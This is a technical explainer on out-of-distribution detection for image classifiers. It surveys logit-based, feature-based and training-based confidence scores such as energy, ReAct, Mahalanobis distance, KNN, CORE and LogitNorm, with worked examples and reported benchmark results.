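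ODIN's tuning also inflated its reported results. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on them, and tested on the rest. They report that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant. However, Zhang and colleagues list ODIN among the methods that set their parameters on test data. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that the original procedure searches 21 values of $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset and replaces it with a search that needs no OOD images.

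Temperature scaling adds almost no computation. The perturbation takes three passes through the network instead of one, because it needs a forward pass to compute the logits, a backward pass to compute the gradient, and another forward pass for the altered image.

### Maximum logit and energy

The highest logit, $\max_c z_c$, can also serve as the score, which takes less computation because it skips the softmax. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) report that this maximum logit outperformed earlier detectors in all their large-scale tasks, which included high-resolution images with hundreds of classes.

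Large sets of classes often include several that look alike, which can make the MSP low even for a familiar image. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives two similar dog breeds a logit of 12 each and every other class 0. The MSP is just under 50%, because the breeds split the probability between them. The maximum logit is still 12, so uncertainty about the breed does not make the image look unfamiliar.

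The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_c e^{z_c/T}$$

and recommend $T=1$, so there is nothing to tune. High energy is suspicious. At $T=1$, the negative energy is the log-sum-exp, which is at least the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, or 1.10 for three classes. It is therefore a smooth version of the maximum logit. The running cost is a sum over the classes.

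Energy and MSP are related by

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = \max_c z_c + E(x)$$

On a known image, the maximum logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms largely cancel. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 test image and a picture of a house number. The network gave them MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

In the original experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a residual network with wide layers, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on Textures, SVHN, Places365, iSUN, and cropped and resized versions of the scene dataset LSUN. Replacing the MSP with energy lowered average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell from 88.5% to 85.2% on Textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on SVHN. For CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, and average AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. Most of these OOD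 datasets differ from CIFAR in much more than their classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about closely related unknown classes.

### When the level of the logits helps and when it misleads

Liu and colleagues justify energy by arguing that training lowers the energy of training images, so that energy tracks how probable an image is. The argument has a gap. The usual training loss for an image with label $y$ is

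$$\log\sum_c e^{z_c} - z_y$$

and adding the same number to all the logits leaves it unchanged. If the true class is dog, the logits of images A and B have exactly the same loss, so training gives the network no direct reason to prefer A's higher level for known images. Any information in the level is a side effect of how the network computes its logits. One plausible source is Pearce and colleagues' filtering effect, which gives familiar images longer feature vectors and therefore larger logits.

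Pairs like A and B may also be unusual. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that ID and OOD images often have similar mean logits, but OOD images tend to have a lower maximum and higher values for the remaining classes. Images C and D fit that description better, since both have a mean of zero. Energy also separates them, as does the average gap, which the paper proposes as a score. If all images had the same mean logit, the average gap and the maximum logit would rank them identically.

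The similar means also explain why ODIN benefits from a high temperature and energy does not. As $T$ grows, the negative energy approaches $T\log K$ plus the mean logit, which barely differs between the groups. Liu and colleagues found that higher temperatures made energy less useful.

With many classes, log-sum-exp can rank images in the wrong order. In a network with 1,000 classes, an image with a logit of 9 for one class and 0 for the rest has a log-sum-exp of 9.12, while an image with a logit of 3 for every class has one of 9.91. Energy ranks the second image as more familiar, although its logits favor no class. The maximum logit ranks the two images correctly, at 9 against 3. The example is extreme, but somewhat raised logits across hundreds of classes can have the same effect.

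The architecture also affects which score does better. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared scores on ImageNet networks with eight OOD datasets. On a ResNet-50, energy had an average AUROC of 82.0% and the MSP 78.8%. On two transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, energy had a slightly lower AUROC than the MSP, with 79.3% against 79.9% on ViT and 84.0% against 85.0% on Swin. Energy still had the lower FPR95 on both transformers, so the better choice there depends on the measure.

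### Entropy with more weight on small probabilities

GEN, a score from 2023 whose name is short for generalised entropy, returns to the softmax probabilities but uses more of them than the MSP. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{GEN}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} p_{(k)}^{\gamma}\left(1-p_{(k)}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

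where $p_{(1)}$ is the highest probability, $p_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. The sum is small when one class has almost all the probability and large when several classes share it.

A small exponent increases the contribution of small probabilities. With $\gamma=0.1$, a class with a probability of 1% contributes 0.63 to the sum, and a class with 0.01% still contributes 0.40. Image C has one serious competitor to the top class and one class that is practically ruled out, while image D has two weak competitors. Their MSPs are the same to three decimals, but GEN (with $\gamma=0.1$ and all three classes) is 1.38 for C and 1.68 for D. With 1,000 classes, the sum of many tiny contributions could outweigh the informative ones, so GEN keeps only the $M$ most probable classes.

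GEN takes little more computation than sorting, but $M$ and $\gamma$ have to be chosen. Because it uses only probabilities, it ignores the overall level of the logits and cannot separate A from B. This hurts detection when the level is informative but helps when it is misleading.

### Clipping, pruning and rescaling the features

The remaining methods alter the features before the last layer turns them into logits, and then usually compute the energy. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, looked at the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet images, the average value was nearly the same for every feature. For OOD images, it varied much more, and a few features had very high values. These peaks can produce a high logit even if the rest of the image has little in common with any known class. ReAct, short for "rectified activations", therefore caps every feature at a constant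 $c$:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Sun and colleagues set $c$ so that 90% of feature values on ID data lie below it.

ASH, short for "activation shaping", seems to do the opposite. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set most of an image's features to zero, keeping only the largest. In the variant called ASH-S, they then multiply the survivors by $e^r$, where

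$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all the features}}{\text{sum of the features that survive}}$$

ASH-P only prunes the features, while ASH-B also sets all the remaining features to the same value. ASH calculates the cut-off from each image's own features, so it needs no statistics from the training data. On ImageNet, ASH-S worked best when it removed 90% of the features.

SCALE computes the same $r$ but multiplies all the features by $e^r$, without pruning any (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*).

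An example with four features shows the difference. In it, a known image has the features (4, 3, 2, 1) and an unknown image has (8, 1, 0.6, 0.4). The logit of the winning class is the sum of the features, so it is 10 for both images. ReAct caps each feature at 4, and the other methods treat the two largest features as the survivors. For the known image, $r = 10/7 \approx 1.43$ and $e^r \approx 4.17$. For the unknown image, $r = 10/9 \approx 1.11$ and $e^r \approx 3.04$.

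| Method | Known image: winning logit | Unknown image: winning logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 10 | 10 |
| ReAct | 10 | 6 |
| ASH-P (pruning only) | 7 | 9 |
| ASH-S (pruning and rescaling) | 29.2 | 27.3 |
| SCALE (rescaling only) | 41.7 | 30.4 |

ReAct caps an unknown image's largest feature values. SCALE instead multiplies the whole feature vector, including the largest values, by a smaller number than it would use for a known image, because those values make up most of the total. Both methods exploit the fact that an unknown image's total tends to depend on a few features.

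In the table, pruning alone ranks the images in the wrong order because more of the known image's total comes from small features. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that feature values follow a normal distribution cut off at zero and that the ratio of mean to spread is higher for ID images. In their ImageNet tests, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more. But in the original ASH experiments on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ASH-P lowered average FPR95 from plain energy's 58.4% to 50.3%. The two groups used different sets of OOD images, so pruning probably doesn't always hurt. Rescaling helped in both papers, and the ASH version that used it reached an average FPR95 of 22.8%.

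ReAct's main experiment used the same published ResNet-50 and four OOD datasets: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places365, and Textures.

| OOD dataset | FPR95, energy | FPR95, energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.7% | 20.4% |
| SUN | 59.3% | 24.2% |
| Places365 | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Textures | 53.7% | 47.3% |
| Average | 58.4% | 31.4% |

The average AUROC rose from 86.2% to 93.0%. Sun and colleagues chose the cap using images of random noise, so the gain did not depend on examples from the test datasets. But when they lowered the cap so that only 65% of ID feature values fell below it, FPR95 rose to 74.6%, worse than without ReAct. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18's FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 32.9%.

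All these rules depend on how a particular kind of network distributes its feature values. ASH suits networks whose ReLU units leave many features at or near zero. Transformers normalise their features, which spreads the values more evenly, and Yang and colleagues found that ASH fell to nearly chance on their ImageNet ViT. ASH's first author has since moved away from altering features. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) observes that many detectors lose performance on a new architecture, and proposes rescaling the logits instead.

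### Keeping the original predictions

The maximum logit, energy and GEN scores are computed from the network's output, so they cannot change a prediction. ODIN alters the image, but only for detection. The predicted label comes from its first forward pass, which uses the original image.

With ReAct and ASH, classification accuracy depends on which logits the system uses to choose the label. Using logits from the modified features can reduce accuracy. In the ReAct experiment, ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.08% to 73.75%. Taking the label from the original features and using the modified ones only for the score keeps accuracy at 75.08%, but the system has to run the last layer twice. For a ResNet-50, the second run adds about 2 million multiplications to roughly 4 billion, so there is little reason to accept the accuracy loss.

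Xu and colleagues present SCALE as safe even when the same scaled logits are used for both classification and detection, since multiplying all the features by the same positive number should preserve the order of the classes. This is guaranteed only if the last layer adds the same offset to every class. Suppose the features contribute 2.0 to one class and 1.9 to another, and the offsets are 0 and 0.2. The second class has the higher logit, 2.1 compared with 2.0. After the features are multiplied by 4, the first class has the higher logit, 8.0 compared with 7.8. Such reversals must be rare in practice, because Xu and colleagues report the same ImageNet accuracy of 76.18% with and without SCALE, but classifying with the original logits is the only way to guarantee that no predictions change.

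## How do post-hoc scores use distances between features?

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. A much smaller network might have three features and two classes, with the first feature as the dog logit and the second as the cat logit. The features (3, 1, 0.2) and (3, 1, 5) then give the same logits, so they get the same MSP, energy and GEN scores. If the third feature lies between 0 and 1 for nearly every training image, a value of 5 strongly suggests that the image is out-of-distribution, but only a score computed directly from the features can reflect this.

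In general, any feature vector splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$h = h_{\text{used}} + h_{\text{ignored}}, \qquad w_c \cdot h_{\text{ignored}} = 0 \ \text{ for every class } c$$

In the example, the feature vector (3, 1, 5) splits into (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5). Some networks have no ignored part. An ImageNet ViT-B, for instance, has 768 features and 1,000 weight vectors, which can cover every direction in the feature space. Distance scores can still help with such networks because they compare an image's features with those of the training images.

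### Mahalanobis distance

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) treat the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Every class has its own mean $\mu_c$, but all the clouds share one shape, which the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes. One pass over the $N$ training images gives the means and

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

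The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where known images vary little. If a class has mean (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second, the point (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1 and the point (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16.

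Lee and colleagues base the Gaussian assumption on the form of the classifier. Multiplying out the distance gives a term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which is the same for all classes, and terms that are linear in $h$. The shared term cancels when we compare classes, which leaves a softmax over linear logits, as in the network's last layer. The distance score keeps this shared term. However, a linear last layer does not imply Gaussian features, because a network with such a layer can have features of any shape.

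As an indirect check that the features in each class are normally distributed, Lee and colleagues labelled each test image with the class whose mean was nearest and found about the same accuracy as with the softmax. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested normality directly and rejected it for every class. With thousands of images per class, such a test rejects normality even when the deviations are harmless, so the rejection alone does not show that the score is bad.

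The original detector has two further parts. Like ODIN, it perturbs the image, here to bring it closer to the nearest class mean. It also computes the distance at several layers and adds the results with learned weights. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each part on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Score | SVHN images caught while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% |
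| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 54.5% |
| With perturbation | 92.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% |
| With both | 96.4% |

The plain distance did worse than ODIN, and the extra parts need tuning. Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights on images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. When they instead used adversarial images (known images altered to fool the classifier), the share of SVHN images detected with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) treats the version tuned on the same kind of outlier as the test as an upper bound. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the learned layer weights for the same reason.

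### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance is much weaker on near-OOD images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause in a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10. They split the distance into one contribution per direction of the feature space. Unknown images were further away than known ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about equally far in all the others. Those other directions made up a large part of the total distance, which masked the difference.

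Their remedy fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$\text{RMD}(x) = \min_c M_c(x) - M_0(x)$$

Here $M_c$ is the distance to class $c$ and $M_0$ is the distance to the overall Gaussian. If two equally common classes have means (10, 0) and (−10, 0) and each has a variance of 1 in both directions, the variance over all the data is 101 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

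| Image | Features | Distance to nearest class | Distance to overall Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (10, 3) | 9 | 9.99 | −0.99 |
| Unknown | (7, 0) | 9 | 0.49 | 8.51 |

The known image is unusual only in a direction unrelated to the classes, and the subtraction removes that direction's contribution. But an unknown image at (10, 3) would also score −0.99, so the relative distance can miss images that are unusual in a way shared by all classes.

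In the CIFAR-100 test, the relative version raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, compared with 80.1% for the MSP. It also raised AUROC from 67.2% to 79.9% with a ViT that was pre-trained on a large dataset but not fine-tuned. After the ViT was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removed most of the uninformative directions.

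### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Sun and colleagues store the feature vector of every training image, scaled to length one. For a new image, they scale the features in the same way, calculate the distance to every stored vector and use the $k$-th smallest distance as the score:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

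Scoring an image by its distance in feature space to the $k$-th nearest training image, rather than the nearest, prevents one odd training image from making an unknown image look familiar. "Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" uses $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100.

A class with two separate groups of images shows how KNN differs from Mahalanobis distance. Suppose six dog images have the unscaled features (−5, 0), (−4, 1), (−4, −1), (5, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1). The three on the left might be close-ups, and the three on the right might show whole dogs. The mean of all six is (0, 0), and the variances are 19 horizontally and 0.67 vertically.

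| New image | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| (−4, 0), inside one group | 0.84 | 1 |
| (0, 0), between the groups | 0 | 4.12 |

The point between the groups is exactly at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, although no training image is anywhere near it.

With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, KNN on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 accepted an average of 29.2% of the images from five OOD datasets, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 38.0% for energy. Mahalanobis distance did much better than KNN on SVHN, accepting 9.2% of images compared with 28.0%, but much worse on Places365, accepting 83.5% compared with 47.8%.

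### Combining features and logits

*ViM* (2022), short for "virtual-logit matching", adds feature information to the logits as an extra class. It first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no offsets, then finds the $D$ directions in which the training features vary most. *In or Out?* (2023) gives the recommended $D$ as 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features and 512 for those with 768 or more. The residual $r$ is the part of a new image's features that lies outside these directions. It differs slightly from the ignored part defined above because the directions come from the training data rather than the weight vectors.

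The length of the residual becomes a virtual logit, and its softmax probability is the score:

$$z_0 = \alpha\lVert r\rVert, \qquad \text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* describes $\alpha$ as the average maximum logit of known images divided by their average residual length. If these averages are 10 and 2, $\alpha$ is 5. An image with logits (10, 5, 5) and a residual of length 1.5 has a virtual logit of 7.5 and a score of 0.07. If the residual has length 3, the virtual logit is 15 and the score is 0.99. ViM ranks images by the virtual logit plus the energy, so either a long residual or weak logits can cause it to flag an image as out-of-distribution.

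CORE (March 2026), short for "confidence and residual", uses the direction of a residual instead of its length. Yang and colleagues split the features relative to the weight vector of the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$h_\parallel = \frac{h\cdot w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y}, \qquad h_\perp = h-h_\parallel$$

CORE averages the residual $h_\perp$ over the training images of each class to get a typical direction $m_c$. A new image's membership score is the cosine of the angle between its $h_\perp$ and $m_{\hat y}$, the typical direction for its predicted class. In the three-feature example, with dog as the predicted class, the vectors (3, 1, 0.2) and (3, 1, 5) have residuals (0, 1, 0.2) and (0, 1, 5). If the typical dog residual points along (0, 1, 0.2), their cosines are 1 and 0.38. CORE then standardizes the cosine and the negative energy, using their means and standard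 deviations on training data, and adds them.

Yang and colleagues describe $h_\perp$ as everything the classifier discards, but this is true only for the predicted class's logit, because the 1 in both residuals is still the cat logit.

They compared CORE with 16 other post-hoc scores on five networks, each with eight OOD datasets. Scores that need training features got the full CIFAR-100 training set, but only about 1% of ImageNet's, or 13 images per class. The table gives average AUROCs for the scores discussed here:

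| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3% | 77.2% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3% | 77.5% | 63.6% | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length one | 81.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| KNN | 81.5% | 80.8% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| ViM | 80.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
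| CORE | 82.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

CORE had the best overall average and came first on all three ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-100, ComboOOD, which adds the Mahalanobis and KNN scores, did better, with 87.7% and 85.1%. The small ImageNet sample favours CORE because it only has to estimate one direction per class. With all the training images, CORE averaged 87.9% over the three ImageNet networks, compared with 86.3% for the scaled Mahalanobis distance. CORE also did less well on the unknown classes most similar to the known ones. On CIFAR-10 images, the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 77.4% with CORE and 79.2% with energy alone.

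Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's success to the perpendicular split, which they expect to make its two scores fail independently. Perpendicular vectors can still be statistically related, and the correlation between the two scores on ID images ranged from 0.06 to 0.49. The combination's largest gain over the better single score, 3.6 points, was on the WideResNet, where the correlation was highest. Independence is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

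### Correlated channels and decision boundaries

GRAM, a score from 2020, uses features from many layers. In each layer, it multiplies the responses of every pair of channels at each position in the image and adds up the products, which shows how strongly the two channels respond together. For each class, it stores the lowest and highest value of each sum across the training images. For a new image, it measures the relative amount by which each sum falls outside the range for the predicted class. It then adds up these deviations within each layer, divides each layer's total by that layer's typical deviation on known images, and adds the results to get the score.

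fDBD, a score from 2024, measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. For each rival class, it divides the gap between the predicted class's logit and the rival's by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The result is the distance from the features to the plane where the two logits are equal. fDBD averages these distances over the rivals and divides by the distance from the features to the mean of all training features. A low value is suspicious. The only statistic it needs from the training set is that mean.

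### Storage and running cost

Yang and colleagues measured the cost of several scores for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, on top of the network's own forward pass:

| Score | Kept from training | Storage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means, inverse covariance | 32 MB | about 0.01 ms |
| KNN | Feature vectors of 1% of the training images | 105 MB | 0.34 ms |
| ViM | A basis for the residual, $\alpha$ | 8 MB | about 0.01 ms |
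| CORE | One direction per class, four scaling constants | 8 MB | under 0.001 ms |

Storing the features of all 1.28 million training images for KNN takes about 10 GB. An exact search then needs 1.28 million × 2,048, or about 2.6 billion, multiplications per image, which is more than half of what ResNet-50 itself needs. Sun and colleagues say that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that the index still needs upkeep whenever the training data change. As a compromise, they suggest grouping the training images of each class and storing only the lowest and highest value of each feature per group.

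### Training features for distance scores

A distance score works best when each known class is compact and far from the others, and ordinary training only partly achieves this. CIDER, a method from 2023, trains for it directly. The network maps each image to a vector $v_i$ of length one, and every class has a prototype $m_c$, also of length one, which is a running average of its images' vectors. The loss is the sum of a compactness term, weighted by $\lambda$, and a dispersion term:

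$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot m_{y_i}/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{v_i\cdot m_c/\tau}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne c} e^{m_c\cdot m_j/\tau}\right)$$

The compactness term pulls each image towards its own prototype. The dispersion term pushes the prototypes apart, ideally to 120 degrees for three classes. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply both terms respond to small differences in angle. After training, CIDER normally applies the KNN score to the features from the layer before $v_i$.

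Sun and colleagues tested a related method, supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away without using prototypes. On CIFAR-10, it cut the share of OOD images that KNN accepted from 29.2% to 11.1% and raised accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. However, they trained the contrastive network for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Unknown classes close to the known ones remained difficult, and KNN with contrastive training still accepted 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images.

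### When distances mislead

With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and errors in its smallest variances distort the distance most. If the true variance in some direction is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, that direction contributes ten times too much to the distance. The matrix often has no inverse, and *Igeood* (2022) notes that practitioners then use a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions with no measured variance.

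In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) attribute much of the trouble to strong variation in the lengths of feature vectors, which a Gaussian with a shared covariance describes badly. Scaling the vectors to length one consistently improved Mahalanobis distance across 44 networks. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the same step raised AUROC on the ResNet-50 from 63.6% to 82.5%. After scaling, using all the training images instead of 1% added only 1.4 points, so the varying lengths seem to have been a bigger problem there than the number of images.

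Nearest-neighbour scores have a different weakness in high dimensions, called hubness. A few stored points, often those near the centre of the data, become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other points. An unknown image can then get a small distance because it is close to a hub. Yang and colleagues attribute KNN's AUROC of 44.8% on the ViT to hubness, but they did not count how often each stored image was a neighbour. Another possible cause is the small sample, because with 13 images per class, any $k$ above 13 puts the $k$-th neighbour in another class. Storing 10% of the training images lowered the AUROC to 37.0%, but storing all of them raised it to 77.8%. Scores based on class means or directions do not use individual neighbours.

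Changing the distance cannot fix the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues measured. Gillis and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, call this overlap feature collapse and show how much it can depend on the network. They trained two networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested a score closely related to Mahalanobis distance that needs no labels. The score learns 32 directions along which the features of known images are close to zero, then measures how far a new image's features are from zero along them. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, its AUROC was 22% on a small convolutional network and 79% on a WideResNet. One remedy is to learn better features. Another is to use earlier layers, as GRAM and the full Mahalanobis detector do, because an image may still look unusual there before the later layers map it onto a known class.

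## How can training make a network's own confidence fall on unfamiliar images?

Post-hoc scores are limited to the features and logits that ordinary training produces. A different loss or output layer can change both, but the training images still all belong to known classes, so the network is never trained directly on how to respond to unknown ones. Some methods train an extra output to predict the network's own mistakes. Others change how the logits are computed so that training no longer pushes confidence up on every image. With both kinds of method, the network produces the confidence score itself, so it needs no stored training features at test time.

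### A learned confidence output

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, add a small branch that takes the same features as the logit layer and outputs one number $c$ between 0 and 1. There are no labels for confidence, so the loss has to push $c$ down on some images and up on others. DeVries and Taylor compare this to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose marks for each one, so their requests show which questions they were unsure about.

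For the network, a hint moves the predicted probabilities towards the correct answer before the loss is calculated:

$$p'_i = c\,p_i + (1-c)\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The loss for an image with true class $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p'_y - \lambda \log c$$

The left term is the usual classification loss, computed with the adjusted probability. The right term is the penalty for using the hint. At $c=1$ there is no hint, so the penalty is zero. As $c$ approaches 0, the hint comes closer to revealing the whole answer and the penalty grows without limit.

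Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and the branch outputs $c=0.5$. The adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which reduces the classification loss by 0.77, from 1.20 to 0.43. The hint also adds a penalty of 0.69$\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss if $\lambda$ is below about 1.1. If the true class already had a probability of 0.9, the same hint would reduce the classification loss by only 0.05.

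For a fixed $p_y$, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best value of $c$:

$$c^* = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}\right)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the best $c$ is 1 when the true class's probability $p_y$ is at least two thirds, 0.48 when $p_y$ is 0.3, and 0.33 when $p_y$ is zero. The branch does not receive the label, so it has to learn which features tend to go with a low $p_y$.

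The method needed three adjustments to work well. During training, $c$ often drifted to 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor change $\lambda$ after each step to keep the average of $-\log c$ near a fixed budget, 0.3 in their experiments. Some networks relied on hints instead of learning difficult class boundaries, so they give hints for only half of each batch. Large networks also soon classify every training image correctly, which leaves the branch no mistakes to learn from, so they make the images harder by cropping and flipping them and masking random regions.

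At test time the network receives no hints, and $c$ is the score. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks on a pool of images from Tiny ImageNet and two scene datasets, LSUN and iSUN. FPR95 is again the miss rate on the OOD images.

| Network | FPR95, MSP of an ordinary network | FPR95, $c$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy with the branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 40.9% | 28.9% | 95.8% | 95.6% |
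| WideResNet | 36.1% | 23.3% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| VGG13 | 41.6% | 19.2% | 94.7% | 94.6% |

On house numbers (SVHN), networks with the branch were about 0.1 points more accurate than ordinary ones. DeVries and Taylor conclude that the branch neither harms nor significantly improves accuracy.

The branch learns to predict errors on known images (failure detection), and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* describes $c$ as a score for both failures and OOD images. But nothing in the loss lowers $c$ on images unlike any in the training set. On two-dimensional toy data, $c$ was low where the classes were mixed and high where there was only one class. The method therefore depends on unknown images having features like those of difficult known ones.

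DeVries and Taylor's experiment suggests that misclassified images often work in place of OOD images for setting the threshold. When they switched from OOD images to misclassified CIFAR-10 images, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate rose only from 9.7% to 10.6% for the WideResNet. For the DenseNet, it rose from 10.9% to 12.7%, which was worse than the 11.8% that the MSP reached with a threshold set the same way.

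### Why cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits

The confidence branch does nothing about overconfidence in the class probabilities themselves. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trace that overconfidence to the length of the logit vector. Its direction decides which class wins, while its length only affects how confident the network is. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one for a training image:

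| Logits | Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 0.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

When a network already classifies an image correctly, lengthening its logit vector still lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps lengthening these vectors long after it has stopped correcting mistakes. Unfamiliar images pass through the same layers, so their logit vectors grow too. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average length was 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for unfamiliar SVHN images.

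The remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logits $z$ by their length during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_c e^{z_c/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

All four rows of the table then have the same loss, and the network can lower it only by changing the direction of the logit vector. The constant $\tau$ fixes the length of the logit vector at $1/\tau$, which is 25 for the CIFAR-10 value of 0.04. If $\tau$ is too large, the loss stays high even with the best direction. With ten classes and $\tau=1$, it cannot fall below 0.80. Wei and colleagues chose $\tau$ using random noise in place of OOD images, so the method needs some tuning but no collected outliers.

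At test time, the score is the ordinary MSP, computed from the raw logits. After training with LogitNorm, the logits had an average length of 1.48 for the known images (CIFAR-10) and 0.49 for SVHN images, a ratio of about three. With ordinary training, the ratio was only 1.2.

It isn't clear why this happens, since the loss ignores length and gives the network no direct reason to make known images' logits longer. The difference may again come from the filtering effect that Pearce and colleagues described, which ordinary training may partly hide by lengthening all logits. Shortening the logits is not enough by itself to improve detection. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on length to the ordinary loss, the average lengths fell to 1.90 for known images and 1.74 for unknown ones, and the average AUROC on six OOD datasets dropped from 91.6% to 73.3%.

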